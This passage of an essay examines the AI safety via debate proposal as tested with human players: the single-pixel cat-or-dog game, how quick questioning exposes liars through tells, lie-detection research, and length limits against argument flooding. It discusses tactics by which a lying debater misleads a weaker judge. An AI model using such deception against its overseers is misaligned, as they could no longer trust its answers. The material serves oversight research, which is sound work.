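# Designing a debate game for human judges: turns, short statements and pace

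## The debate game and its cat-or-dog version for people

In a debate game, two debaters argue over a question in front of a judge who knows less than they do, and the judge picks one winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, all at the AI company OpenAI, proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check alone. They hoped that a person who could not find the right answer unaided would still recognise it after two capable systems had attacked each other's answers.

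The debate proposal responds to a limit in the usual ways of teaching AI systems what people want. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. When they can't perform a task themselves, such as steering a robot through a backflip, they may still be able to rate the result. But in harder tasks, an answer can look fine and contain a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice. Developers could train a second system to point out such flaws, but its criticisms may also have flaws that the rater misses. The first system therefore needs a chance to reply, and the second a chance to answer that reply. This exchange becomes a debate, which continues until a person can decide.

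### The rules and the claim they rest on

Irving and colleagues define the simplest version in five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's win is the other's loss. Each debater plays to maximise its own chance of winning.

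The judge also needs an instruction for step 4, and the suggested one is to pick whoever "said the most useful true thing". Nobody checks the verdict against the correct answer, because in the intended use nobody knows it. Debaters are therefore rewarded only for convincing the judge, not for being right.

The running example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought about passports, and learns of the problem only because Alice had a reason to look for it.

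Whether the debate game helps the judge find the truth depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is so, a debater who lies makes it easy for the opponent to win, and each does best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible while searching for whatever the other has missed. Irving and colleagues hope that this is how debaters behave in every Nash equilibrium of the game, a situation in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Two more hopes depend on this one. The first is that AI systems could reach such an equilibrium through self-play (practising against copies of themselves, as AlphaZero did with the board game Go), and the second is that debaters would end up about as capable as systems trained without any safety measures.

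None of this has been proved for human judges, and Irving and colleagues say the central claim is an empirical matter for each setting. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a study with human debaters, treats the claim as a hypothesis about optimal debate and notes that even strong human debaters make mistakes, such as misreading the story under discussion. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano pointed out in 2020 that a liar can also build an argument so long and complicated that the honest side finds no short rebuttal, a problem that *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) recounts.

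A judge can't detect even a short lie without something to check it against. If two debaters have seen how a coin landed and the judge never will, one can say heads and the other tails, and nothing they add will help the judge decide who is right. Irving and colleagues therefore require that debaters be unable to lie about what they reveal from the disputed material. This verified evidence can be a small region of an enormous photograph or a passage from a web page. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, it consists of quotations from the story.

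Verified evidence restricts a liar even when the judge sees very little of it. In the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving described a debate about whether quantum computers can solve every problem in NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. If a debater opened with a false definition of NP, the opponent could point to the definition on Wikipedia, and the debate would be over once the judge read it. A liar therefore has to tell the truth about anything the judge can look up and put the falsehood somewhere harder to check, such as inside a made-up algorithm. The honest debater then asks for the details of the algorithm and tries to narrow the dispute to a line of algebra that the judge can check.

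### Why people played the debaters

In 2018 no AI system could carry on an argument like that in ordinary language. The philosopher Amanda Askell, who worked with Irving on the project, said in a talk at EA Global London that year that the team was using humans "as a proxy" until language models were good enough. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) compare this to the "Wizard of Oz" technique from human-computer interaction research, in which a person plays the part of the machine, except that in their version everyone knows about the substitution.

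People stand in for the AI debaters in these trials, but the judge is a person, as planned for debates between AIs. The trials therefore bear directly on whether people judge well enough. Irving and Askell thought either answer was possible. A biased judge would do better with debate than without it if they change course once somebody points out the bias, but worse if they are happy to hear the bias confirmed, because the debaters would learn to appeal to it.

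AI systems can now act as the debaters. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debates between two AI systems raised human judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.61%.

The early trials also changed how debaters get their answers. In the original proposal, both debaters choose their own answers, which may be the same, and the hope is that training leaves both of them honest. In the trials with people, the experimenters assigned one player, the honest debater, to argue for the correct answer and the other, the liar, to argue for a wrong one. Irving and colleagues explain that people may be inclined to tell the truth in ways that AI systems would not be. If two human players chose their own answers, both might be honest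 out of habit, and their game would not test whether lying helps a player win.

Assigned roles also make the result easier to interpret. If the honest debater can beat any liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and a system that learns to play optimally will become honest. Beating a clumsy liar proves little, so Irving and Askell suggested letting debaters practise against one another and keeping those who won more often. They admitted that even then there might be a better lie that nobody had thought of. For questions in a specialist field, Irving described in the interview a simple procedure of finding two experts who agree on the answer, flipping a coin, and telling one of them that he now wins only by lying.

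Debate is meant to help people supervise systems more capable than they are, but in 2018 most systems were less capable than people. To put the judge at a disadvantage anyway, Irving and colleagues gave the debaters information that the judge could not see and limited how much of it they could convey. In their words, they replaced "thinks better" with "knows more". *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) makes a similar argument about expertise. If non-experts can find a mechanism that reliably gets helpful answers out of human experts, a similar mechanism may work on an AI system whose knowledge exceeds everyone's. If they cannot, they are unlikely to succeed with such a system.

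This substitution is sensible, but it reproduces only part of the gap. A person who has seen a picture that the judge has not seen still thinks at human speed and has to keep a false story straight in a human memory. A liar may give himself away through what Irving and Askell call a tell, such as a tone of voice, a failure to meet the judge's eye, or the extra seconds it takes to make up something plausible. When the judge catches a liar that way, the honest debater has won for a reason that may not apply to an AI.

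### The single-pixel game

In the first game that OpenAI's researchers built for human players, two debaters see a photograph. The judge sees a blank screen and has to decide whether the photograph shows a cat or a dog. Irving and colleagues put up a prototype website for the game. They also ran an experiment in which software played every role, using pictures of handwritten digits.

The debaters may say anything to the judge, true or false, in the same room or over a text channel. They may also draw rectangles on the photograph. The judge sees where the rectangles are but not what is inside them. Each debater may reveal one pixel per game, and the site guarantees that this pixel is genuine. In the 2018 version a debater can reveal it at any point, while Irving and Askell place the reveal at the end of the debate. The judge therefore sees at most two verified pixels of the photograph. Irving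 and colleagues suggest a similar game with a hidden Wikipedia page and a limit of one revealed word.

Asking whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog has several advantages as a debate experiment. The experimenters know the right answer and the debaters can see it at a glance, but either answer is plausible to a judge who can't see the picture. Photographs are plentiful. Neither debater can settle the question with a complete proof, because that would require a huge list of pixels and an explanation of how they fit together. The single-pixel game meets most of Irving and Askell's criteria for a good debate task. They marked it down because it has no obvious connection with human biases, it is quite unrealistic, and a judge can easily get the lying debater to show signs of lying.

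OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post that announced the proposal, describes a typical game. The picture shows a cat. Alice is honest, and Bob has to argue that it shows a dog. Alice draws a small, thin rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob cannot agree that it is an eye. If he denied that the spot is green, Alice would reveal the pixel and he would lose. So he accepts that it is green but says that the dog is playing in grass and the spot is a blade of it.

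This is a decent lie because a green pixel fits Bob's story as well as Alice's, so revealing the pixel now would be a waste. Alice instead points out that if it were grass, there would also be green at the top or bottom of the thin rectangle. Bob now has to explain pixels he did not choose to talk about. He can falsely say that they are green, which one pixel can disprove, or he can invent a reason why this blade of grass stops short, which will have consequences of its own. According to OpenAI, the game continues until the two disagree about a particular pixel and Bob has no plausible explanation left. Alice then reveals that pixel and wins.

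Irving and Askell give a second example, and Askell narrated the same debate in her London talk. The photograph shows a puppy with long ears in front of a brick background. Red is honest and argues that the animal is a dog. Red first draws a rectangle around one ear and calls it long and floppy. Blue answers that the animal is a cat and draws a smaller rectangle around part of the same ear that, on its own, looks like the pointed ear of a cat.

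Red agrees that the shape looks like an ear sloping to the right, but says that part of the head would then have to be in a neighbouring spot, where there is only brick. Blue accepts that the spot is brick, presumably because denying it would lose the game, and says the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. Red replies that there would then be an edge where the bricks cut across the animal, and draws a rectangle where that edge should be. The rectangle is all one colour, so Blue resigns.

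Neither debater revealed a pixel in this second debate, because the threat of a reveal was enough. If Blue had insisted that there was an edge, Blue would have had to say where, and Red could have used one reveal to show that the claim was false.

### Why one pixel is enough

Irving and colleagues say that the limit of one pixel "is not serious", for a reason that applies to every colour claim in the game. Suppose Alice says that a certain pixel is black. If it is white, Bob can reveal it and win. If he doesn't, he in effect admits that she is right, so the judge can accept her claim without seeing the pixel. A debater can therefore describe a large part of the picture to the judge without revealing any pixel. Irving and colleagues conclude that the remaining limits are the length of the debate and whether the judge can follow it.

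The reasoning holds only if the judge treats one exposed lie as decisive, whatever else the liar has said. Irving and colleagues make this a general rule of the debate game, so a debater needs to find a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent gave several. In competitive debating, by contrast, a speaker loses marks for leaving an opposing argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues worried that human judges would find their rule unintuitive, and would go on believing a liar's emotionally convincing point after the opponent had shown that one of the liar's weaker points was misleading.

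The other condition is that the honest debater can find a pixel that contradicts the lie. A pixel can show that a spot is green, but not that the green is an eye. In both debates above, the liar accepted every colour and lied about what the colours meant, and the honest debater made progress only by finding another place where the false meaning predicted the wrong colour. This is fairly easy with an eye or an ear. If a feature has no such place, or the honest debater fails to find it in time, the right to reveal one pixel would help much less.

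Irving and Askell describe how the honest player forces the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller regions, until a single pixel is enough to reveal the lie. Irving and colleagues give a mathematical example of the same method. Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are up to some very large number. She must also say how many are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is false, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in the same way and Bob points again, until they are arguing about one number, which the judge can test.

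For example, suppose Alice says there are seven primes between 1 and 16, when there are six. She correctly says that four are in the lower half, which leaves three for the upper half, so Bob points there. She splits the three into one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob points to the second group, and she says it has one prime among 13 and 14 and another among 15 and 16. Bob points to the last pair, and Alice is left claiming that 15 is prime. The judge divides 15 by 3 and sees that it isn't. Four rounds were enough to narrow sixteen numbers to one, and the judge never had to count primes.

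Simple arithmetic can illustrate how quickly such a search could go for a picture, though it is not a measurement. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144 pixels, or 2¹⁸. If each exchange halves the area in dispute, the debaters reach a single pixel after 18 exchanges. A picture with sides twice as long would take only two more.

Real debates about pictures don't divide as neatly as a count of primes. The primes in two halves of a range add up to the primes in the whole, so a false total must leave a false count in at least one half. The label "dog" is not a sum of what is in the left and right halves of a picture. Red won by turning from the ear to the bricks, and the debate ended after three statements from each side. The figure of 18 shows that a short debate can in principle reach any point in a large picture, but not that an honest debater will always find the right one.

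### What happened when people played

The published results are brief. Irving and colleagues report that they played cat against dog informally on the website. They write that lying is "extremely difficult" as long as the players know how to play, and that the honest debater usually wins. OpenAI's post also says that the honest side "tends to win", and mentions that the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar. Irving and Askell write that the honest debater wins most of the time.

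None of them gives a count of games, players or wins. A judge guessing between cat and dog would be right half the time, so "usually" means better than guessing, but the honest debater could have won six games in ten or nineteen in twenty. The 2018 proposal left formal experiments to future work. In March 2019 Irving still described the total number of debates with people in all three roles, on any subject, as "a very small, informal number".

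This is encouraging, but it is very weak experimental evidence. Irving and colleagues add that someone could accept it for cats and dogs and still doubt that debate works for complex moral questions, where the judge may start with a wrong conviction and refuse to give it up. Irving and Askell found it hard to tell whether the honest debater's success in the game was a real result or an artifact that would not carry over to training an AI, and they held off on running the full experiment until they had a more careful design.

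## Pace: why quick questioning lets the honest player win too easily

Irving and Askell doubted the single-pixel game partly because a judge can win it by rushing the liar. In OpenAI's May 2018 post, Irving and colleagues say they "usually limit the rate at which the judge can solicit information" to be fairer to the liar, because people find it hard to construct a detailed lie.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell explain that without such a limit, a judge can ask each player to spend 15 seconds naming as many details of the picture as possible. The honest player can easily name many true details, while a human liar may struggle to lie fluently at that speed. They say this trick ruins the game and, worse, ruins it in favour of the honest player.

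Irving and his co-authors do not say how many questions the judge could ask per minute, how often anyone tried the 15-second trick, or how the honest win rate changed. The remark in OpenAI's post still affects how to read the informal results. If players usually limited the judge's questions, the honest side won most of its games under a rule that already protected the liar, although how well it did so is unknown.

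### Questions per minute, time to answer, words per minute

A debate can be fast in several ways, and a rule about one doesn't restrict the others. The rate of questioning is how much information the judge may ask for in a given time. The response time is how long a debater has to answer. The speaking rate is how many words a debater says per minute.

OpenAI limited the rate of questioning. A judge who asked one question every ten minutes would respect that limit, but could still catch the liar out by insisting on an immediate answer. Even twenty questions sent at once would give the liar time to work out consistent answers if the judge allowed a day for the reply.

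The 15-second trick asks for as many details as possible in a very short time, so it also rewards whoever talks faster. Some competitive debaters talk fast enough to make more claims than their opponent can answer, but that is a separate problem, and a length limit is the more natural remedy for it. A pace limit restricts the rate of questioning or sets a minimum response time.

### What the liar has to do in 15 seconds

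Suppose the judge asks both players for details about the picture of the puppy in front of the bricks. Red, who is honest, looks at the picture and reports that the ears are long and hang down, and that the animal is in front of a brick wall. Red does not have to check these details against one another, because they all come from the same picture. If the judge asks about the ears again five minutes later, Red can look at the picture again.

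Blue has to describe a cat while looking at a picture of a dog. Each detail Blue invents must suit a cat, agree with everything Blue has already said, and be consistent with the pixel that Red may reveal. Blue also has to remember each detail.

Blue does have an easier option, which Irving and Askell do not discuss. Much of a photograph has nothing to do with the animal's species. Blue can describe the bricks as quickly and truthfully as Red, and needs to invent only details about the animal. A judge who accepts any detail will therefore learn less than one who asks only about the animal's face.

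A long list of details is much more dangerous for the liar than a short one, because each new detail can contradict any of the earlier ones. Suppose a liar invents *n* details, and any two of them have a 5% chance (a made-up figure) of contradicting each other. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so if the contradictions are independent and the judge notices every one, the liar escapes with probability 0.95^(*n*(*n* − 1)/2). Three details make 3 pairs, and the liar escapes about 86% of the time. Ten details make 45 pairs, and the liar escapes about 10% of the time.

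| Invented details | Pairs | Liar escapes, 5% chance of a clash per pair | Liar escapes, 1% chance of a clash per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 86% | 97% |
| 5 | 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 10 | 45 | 10% | 64% |
| 20 | 190 | under 0.01% | 15% |

The last column shows what extra time might do. Liars who can check each new detail against the old ones will contradict themselves less often. If checking lowers the chance that any two details clash from 5% to 1%, a list of ten details becomes about as safe as a list of five was without checking.

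Mixing in true details also helps the liar. If six of the ten details are true, the 15 pairs among those six cannot clash, which leaves 30 pairs that can. With a 5% chance of a clash per pair, the liar escapes about 21% of the time.

The calculation overestimates the judge, who will miss some contradictions in practice. Contradictions also aren't really independent of one another, since a liar who describes his own cat from memory will give details that fit together quite well. And an honest player may misread a shadow and contradict himself. But unless the liar can make the chance of a contradiction very small, having to give many details seriously threatens him and only slightly threatens the honest player.

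### What research on lying supports

*Lying Takes Time* (2017), by Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, combined 114 studies with 3,307 participants in total. A computer timed participants as they answered questions, sometimes truthfully and sometimes falsely. In one common version, the colour of a question tells participants whether to lie. In the studies that reported average times, lies took 115 milliseconds longer on average than truthful answers.

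The standardised difference, *d*, was 1.049 after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. Psychologists conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. Suchotzki and colleagues calculated *d* by dividing the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences within each person, so a large *d* means that people were consistently slower when they lied, but not necessarily much slower.

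Suchotzki and colleagues give several reasons why lying should take more effort than telling the truth, and all of them apply to Blue. Liars often have to make something up. They must avoid contradicting themselves or anything the listener knows, keep the truth in mind without letting it slip out, and watch both their own behaviour and the listener's.

Still, the participants in these studies mostly classified words or answered simple questions by pressing a key, and didn't have to invent details such as a cat's ears. The 115 milliseconds probably reflect the time needed to hold back a true answer and leave out most of the time needed to invent a false one. A judge would also have trouble hearing a delay of about a tenth of a second.

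Results from interviews are much weaker. Two earlier meta-analyses of ordinary interviews found differences in response time of only *d* = 0.02 and *d* = 0.13, neither statistically significant. Suchotzki and colleagues point out that the interviewers often used stopwatches, recorded few answers and did not ask for speed. They also warn that their own result may not carry over to face-to-face conversation. A debate with a human judge resembles an interview more than a computer task, so the judge may learn almost nothing from the liar's delays in an unhurried debate.

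The evidence that hurry makes the difference is weak. The average *d* was 1.285 in studies where participants were told to respond as fast as possible and 0.971 in the others, a gap that could plausibly be due to chance (*p* = .081).

There is some dispute even about the direction of the effect. None of the 114 studies found that people were significantly slower to tell the truth. But Suchotzki and colleagues had left out another study with a strongly reversed result, because its participants always lied by giving the more frequent of two answers. Mapala, Warmelink and Linkenauger (2017) later found that liars answered faster on the questions that required a lie, while a control group of truth-tellers answered all the questions equally quickly. Mapala and colleagues doubt that the earlier laboratory results generalise to realistic settings.

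Köbis et al. (2019), in *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty*, describe mixed results on whether people who face a temptation are more inclined to lie or to tell the truth when they act on impulse. This matters little for the debate game, because the experimenter decides who lies and the liar only has to do it well.

#### Counting details

A judge who uses the 15-second trick can notice who has more to say instead of timing pauses, and this is a much better sign of lying than delay. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports nine studies in which people judged true and false accounts, mostly of what somebody had just been doing on a university campus. Judges who could use any sign they liked did no better than chance, while those who looked only at the level of detail were right 59% to 79% of the time.

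The highest figure came from live interviews with 23 people who told the truth and 21 who lied. Four interviewers scored each account for detail from 0 to 10 and accepted it as true if it scored 6 or more. They correctly classified 91% of the true accounts and 67% of the false ones.

A debate judge has an easier task than these interviewers, because one of the two debaters must be lying and the judge can compare them. The fourth of the nine studies used interview transcripts in German, in which trained coders had counted an average of 38 details in true accounts and 26 in false ones, with standard deviations of about 15 and 10. If the counts follow a bell curve, a true account picked at random contains more details than a random false one about 75% of the time. So a judge could be right in three debates out of four just by choosing the debater who gives more details. This is only an illustration,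 since a person's account of the last half hour is not a debate about a picture, but it shows that an honest win rate of 75% might not be evidence that judges followed the arguments.

Verschuere and colleagues mention limits that matter here. The experimenters told the liars to lie, as happens in a debate game, but the truth-tellers were recalling an event and were willing to describe it at length. When more is at stake, liars may add details to make their stories more credible. A debater who practises will surely learn to do this, and an AI debater can produce plausible detail for either side without hesitation.

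#### Mental load and preparation

Aldert Vrij and other psychologists have tried to make lies easier to spot by making interviews more mentally demanding. An interviewer may ask for a story in reverse order, or ask something the suspect cannot have prepared for. In theory, lying already takes mental effort, so a liar has less capacity to spare. Suchotzki and colleagues cite several studies in which such methods burdened liars in particular and made observers more accurate. A judge who asks quick questions about a hidden picture is doing something similar.

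Researchers disagree about how much these methods help. A meta-analysis cited by Verschuere and colleagues found that the methods give an accuracy of 60%, or 55% after a correction for publication bias. People without any special method average about 54%, so the corrected improvement is only about one percentage point.

In *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying*, Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues looked at response times in 21 studies with 792 participants. People consistently told the truth faster than they lied, but the studies gave no evidence that extra mental load widened the gap. They therefore provide good evidence that lying takes effort, but much less that adding to the effort exposes the liar.

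Preparation should weaken the effect of a hard question, because an unexpected question is only a problem for someone without an answer ready. One detailed theory of lying predicts that rehearsal makes a lie easier. But Suchotzki and colleagues describe the experiments on practice as inconclusive, and the number of trials made no clear difference in their own analysis.

Coaching had a much clearer effect. In 17 studies where participants learned how the test worked or how to beat it, *d* fell to 0.128, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some participants slowed down their true answers. A liar in a debate cannot do the same, because the judge compares his answers with his opponent's. But the result suggests that timing cues stop working once people know about them.

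#### Pauses

Judges may react to a pause whether or not it is a reliable sign of lying. *Slow lies* (Ziano and Wang, 2021) reports 14 experiments in which 7,565 American, British and French participants rated slower answers as less sincere, in situations ranging from small talk to police interrogations. Participants tended to think a slow speaker was suppressing the truth or making something up.

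Telling judges to disregard the pauses solves only part of the problem. In one of the experiments, such an instruction reduced the effect by about half, Ziano told the news site Inverse. To keep pauses from influencing the verdict, researchers have to keep the judge from noticing them.

Quick questioning can also hurt honest debaters, because it favours whoever has the easier task. In the cat-or-dog game, the honest player rarely needs to stop and think, so the liar does most of the pausing. In a debate about quantum computing, the honest expert may need a minute to find the step where the opponent's algorithm fails, while the liar repeats something he prepared earlier. A judge who distrusts pauses would then distrust the honest expert. Listeners do sometimes make allowances. The ScienceAlert article *A slower response makes you come across more insincere, psychologists say* mentions a case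 in which they thought a slow speaker was trying to find the true answer, but it would be unwise to count on this.

### Why an easy honest win is a bad result

A liar who runs out of ideas after six seconds gives himself away with a tell, and a win that depends on a tell may not carry over to AI debaters. In her London talk, Askell gave the example of tells in poker and said it would be rather strange if an AI debater had a tell such as a stutter.

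The honest win rate alone does not show whether the judges followed the arguments or spotted a tell. Suppose honest debaters win 80% of the debates in each of two trials. In the first trial there are no tells, so the judges decide on the arguments alone. In the second, the judges recognise the liar by a tell in half of the debates. In the other half they have only the arguments, and are right 60% of the time. The honest debaters therefore win 50% of all debates because of tells and another 30% on the arguments. Without the tells, their win rate in the second trial would drop to 60%.

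Making lying too hard in a trial is also more dangerous than making it too easy, which may lead researchers to give up on a method that would have worked. When lying is too hard, they may trust a method that fails as soon as the liar is fluent, and they would be relying on it to supervise systems they cannot check in any other way.

Quick questioning also spoils a trial in less obvious ways. When a request for a list of details settles the debate, honest debaters have no reason to practise narrowing a dispute down to one pixel, and judges have no reason to learn to follow them. If the honest side wins nearly every time, experimenters cannot tell whether any other rule helps, because its win rate can hardly rise.

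The obvious remedy is to slow the game down. A rule could give debaters a generous fixed time to respond and show the judge both answers at once, so that the judge never learns who finished first. Showing the judge a written transcript after the debate also hides pauses and tone of voice. Later trials have given the honest debater better support than quickness, such as the quotations from the story in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Slow debates take more of the participants' time, but this is mainly a problem in trials with human debaters.

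### What a slow game keeps

A reasonable objection to protecting the liar this much is that debate can work only if lies are hard to maintain. In OpenAI's example of the cat's green eye, Bob loses because his claim that the eye is a blade of grass does not fit the pixels around it. Rules that make it easier for Bob to keep his story consistent may remove the difficulty that the game depends on. One could add that AI systems have limits too, and that a deadline for a person is a rough substitute for a limit on a machine's computing power.

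The objection is partly right. Some of Bob's difficulty comes from his own limitations, because he thinks slowly, forgets what he said and gets flustered. A slow game removes much of this difficulty, and a notepad would also help. But some of his difficulty comes from the picture. Once Bob has said that the green spot is grass, there may be no further claim that fits both grass and the pixels, and in that case extra time cannot help him.

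The comparison with computing power is less convincing, though a consistent lie may take more computation than the truth. Nobody knows how much computation corresponds to 15 seconds of human thought, and a person's trouble with inventing ten details in that time is weak evidence of how hard it is for a language model.

The experiment with handwritten digits in the 2018 proposal offers some evidence that consistency is hard to maintain even without time pressure. Irving and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, to guess a digit from a handful of pixels, and used it as the judge. Two software players saw the whole digit and took turns revealing genuine pixels, three each. One tried to get the judge to choose the correct digit, and the other tried to get it to choose a wrong one. Before every move, the software explored 10,000 possible continuations.

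The experiment had two versions. In the first, the liar won if the judge preferred any wrong digit, so it could aim for an 8 and switch to a 3 if the revealed pixels made that easier. In the second, called precommitment, the liar had to name its false digit before the first move and won only if the judge preferred that digit to the true one. The honest player won 74.4% of games without precommitment and 88.9% with it. When the players revealed only four pixels in total, precommitment raised the honest win rate from 59.7% to 85.2%.

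The liar in the second version could choose whichever of the nine false digits worked best, but it still did much worse, only because it could no longer adapt its lie to the moves already played. Software of this kind does not hesitate or forget its earlier claims, so these human signs of lying cannot explain the difference. But the experiment involved no language. A liar who can talk has more room to explain away an awkward pixel, as Bob might by inventing a reason why his blade of grass stops short.

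A pace limit should therefore restrict how fast the judge asks questions, not how many the judge may ask in total. In the calculation about invented details, extra time lowers the chance that any two details clash, but ten details still make 45 pairs. If a liar has had all night to prepare those details and the judge still finds a contradiction, the honest side has earned its win. Limiting the judge to three questions would instead protect the liar by reducing the number of pairs to three, which would remove some of the difficulty that the objection rightly wants to keep.

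Researchers could also measure the effect of pace by changing the response time and keeping everything else the same. Suppose the honest player wins 95% of games with 15 seconds per answer, 75% with five minutes and 74% with an hour. Five minutes would then be enough to remove most of the liar's problems with speed, and the honest player's remaining advantage would have to come from something else. If the win rate instead kept falling towards 50% with more time, researchers would have little reason to believe that the arguments had mattered much.

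### Paying the liar more

Irving (2019) also addressed how robust an honest win is in *Safety at OpenAI*, his slides for a talk in April 2019. He argued that debate probably has a threshold for the judge's reasoning ability and morality. Debate can align systems much stronger than the judge if the judge is above this threshold, but otherwise it gets nowhere or ends in disaster. He called this mostly an educated guess. He also thought that people seem to be close to the threshold, so it is important to know how large the safety margin is.

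Irving proposed an experiment to "stretch it until it breaks". Researchers would choose a subject where they know the truth, reward a successful lie more than a successful honest argument, and keep raising the reward for lying until honesty loses. They would then fit a theoretical model to the results and extrapolate. Irving had tried to build such a model but had not found a satisfactory one.

The reward needed to make lying worthwhile could measure the honest player's margin, because the more often honesty wins, the more the experimenter has to pay for a successful lie. Suppose a debater may choose whether to be honest or to lie. An honest win pays 1, a successful lie pays *k*, and the loser gets nothing. If honesty wins 80% of the time and lying 20%, honesty earns 0.8 on average and lying earns 0.2*k*, so lying is the better choice once *k* is more than 4. If honesty wins only 60% of the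 time and lying 40%, *k* only has to be more than 1.5.

These break-even points assume that the chances of winning stay the same as the reward rises. In practice they would probably change, because a debater with more to gain from lying has more reason to practise it. This helps the experiment, since debaters assigned to lie might otherwise treat the role as a chore. With assigned roles, the experimenters would raise the liar's prize and see whether the honest win rate falls.

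More money cannot replace a pace limit, though. In the studies that Suchotzki and colleagues combined, urging people to lie convincingly reduced the difference in response time between lies and truthful answers but did not eliminate it. Only six studies offered a reward, too few to show a clear effect. A liar who stands to win ten times as much will try harder, but he may still be unable to invent ten consistent details in 15 seconds. If researchers ran Irving's experiment with quick questioning, honesty might survive a very high reward for lying simply because the liars had too little time to improve their lies. With a slow pace, a larger prize would give them a reason to spend the extra time on a better lie.

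## Short statements: what length limits prevent and what they cost

A slow game gives the liar time to think, but it also lets both players write at length. Irving and colleagues asked for short statements from the start. They argued that a debate can be short even when the full argument for an answer is far too long for anyone to read.

### One path through the tree of arguments

In the holiday debate, Alice raised the passport problem and Bob replied with the expedited service. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives another version, in which Alaska's defender objects that Bali is too hot and Bali's defender replies that this traveller would rather be too hot than too cold. Alaska's defender then says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in the summer. But it is January, so Bali wins again. The debaters could also have argued about jet lag, the cost of the flight or a business call at an awkward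 hour.

The possible debates about a question form a tree. The question is the root, each possible answer is a branch, and each possible reply divides the branch again. In a debate of six statements, the judge reads only six of the statements in this tree, which contains 1,092 if debaters have three options at every turn and 1,111,110 if they have ten.

Those six statements are informative because the debaters chose them. If Alice can predict which objection to Bali is most likely to convince the judge, she will use that one. If Bob can answer it, he could probably have answered her weaker objections too. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. An amateur can't evaluate a professional's moves but can count the score at the end, and one game between strong players is some evidence of which opening move was better.

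The inference depends on the debaters' skill. If Alice overlooks the one objection that would have ruined the case for Bali, the judge learns little about Bali from her defeat. Irving and Askell accept that answers will get worse when debaters are bad at predicting which arguments will win. They hope that misleading the judge will still be a losing strategy if the two sides are well matched.

Debaters must also stick to their line of argument. If Alice proposes Alaska, Bob counters with Bali, and Alice replies "Wait, no…Hawaii!", Bob should win, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. Irving and colleagues admit that this is unnatural for people, who learn from each other as they talk. They had in mind fully trained debaters who already use their best arguments.

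The debaters can halve a long calculation in the same way as the range of primes, even though every step depends on the one before. Ten halvings reduce 1,000 steps to one. But this works only if the result at each halfway point fits into a short statement.

### Why a proof must not fit

The length limit also affects whether a trial tests debate. One of Irving and Askell's criteria for a good task is that a definitive argument should be longer than the limit. Otherwise, a debater could write out a full proof and ignore the opponent, and the judge would only have to check the proof.

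They give the example of choosing between a certain $2 and a gamble with a 40% chance of paying $1 and a 60% chance of paying $3. On average the gamble pays 0.4 × $1 + 0.6 × $3 = $2.20. If that settles the question, the honest debater can win with one line of arithmetic and the liar has no real chance. Lowering the length limit would not help, because the calculation takes only about 30 characters and a debate could not work with statements shorter than that.

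Researchers therefore have to find questions that need a longer answer. *Writeup* explains that when OpenAI's team turned to physics puzzles in 2019, it looked for ones with no simple, decisive argument for the correct answer and preferred those where a debater has to combine several strands of reasoning.

### How volume helps a liar

American policy debate shows what can happen when debaters gain by making more arguments. Two teams of two students argue for and against a proposal, such as more economic engagement with China. Many read their speeches extremely fast, which debaters call "spreading", a blend of "speed" and "reading".

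In Radiolab's *Debatable* (2016), Scott Harris, director of debate at the University of Kansas, explains how debaters began talking so fast in the 1960s. One team presented eight arguments, and its slower opponents answered only six. The judge decided that the slower team had lost because it left two unanswered. Teams then talked faster so that they could answer everything, and their opponents added more arguments, until, in Harris's view, some debaters went "way too far".

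Even if nobody lies, the scoring rewards the team that can prepare and read out the most material, which has little to do with who is right. One student told a judge that fast debate favours rich schools, because they can pay coaches to help with the research.

Volume is even more useful to a debater who doesn't care about the truth. In *Debates and the Globetrotters*, the anthropologist Eugenie Scott (1994) coined the term "Gish gallop" for a tactic she named after Duane Gish, a creationist who often debated biologists. According to the National Center for Science Education, which she used to direct, she later described it as putting out a mass of information, accurate or not, that the opponent cannot possibly refute in the time available. The tactic works because a simple false claim can sound convincing but take a long time to refute, as Talk.Origins Archive's *Debating Creationists* notes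 in its summary of her essay.

Suppose a false claim takes 10 seconds to make and a minute to refute, and each side has eight minutes. The liar can make 48 claims but the honest debater can refute only eight, so a judge who counts unanswered points will find 40 in the liar's favour. A cap on the length of each statement reduces this advantage. If the liar can make only three claims before the honest debater replies, the honest debater can refute them all in three minutes.

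### What fast speech does to the listener

Fast delivery may also make the judge less careful. Psychologists test this by giving some listeners strong arguments and others weak ones. Attentive listeners should find the strong arguments much more convincing, so if that difference shrinks when the speaker talks faster, the listeners are probably examining the arguments less closely.

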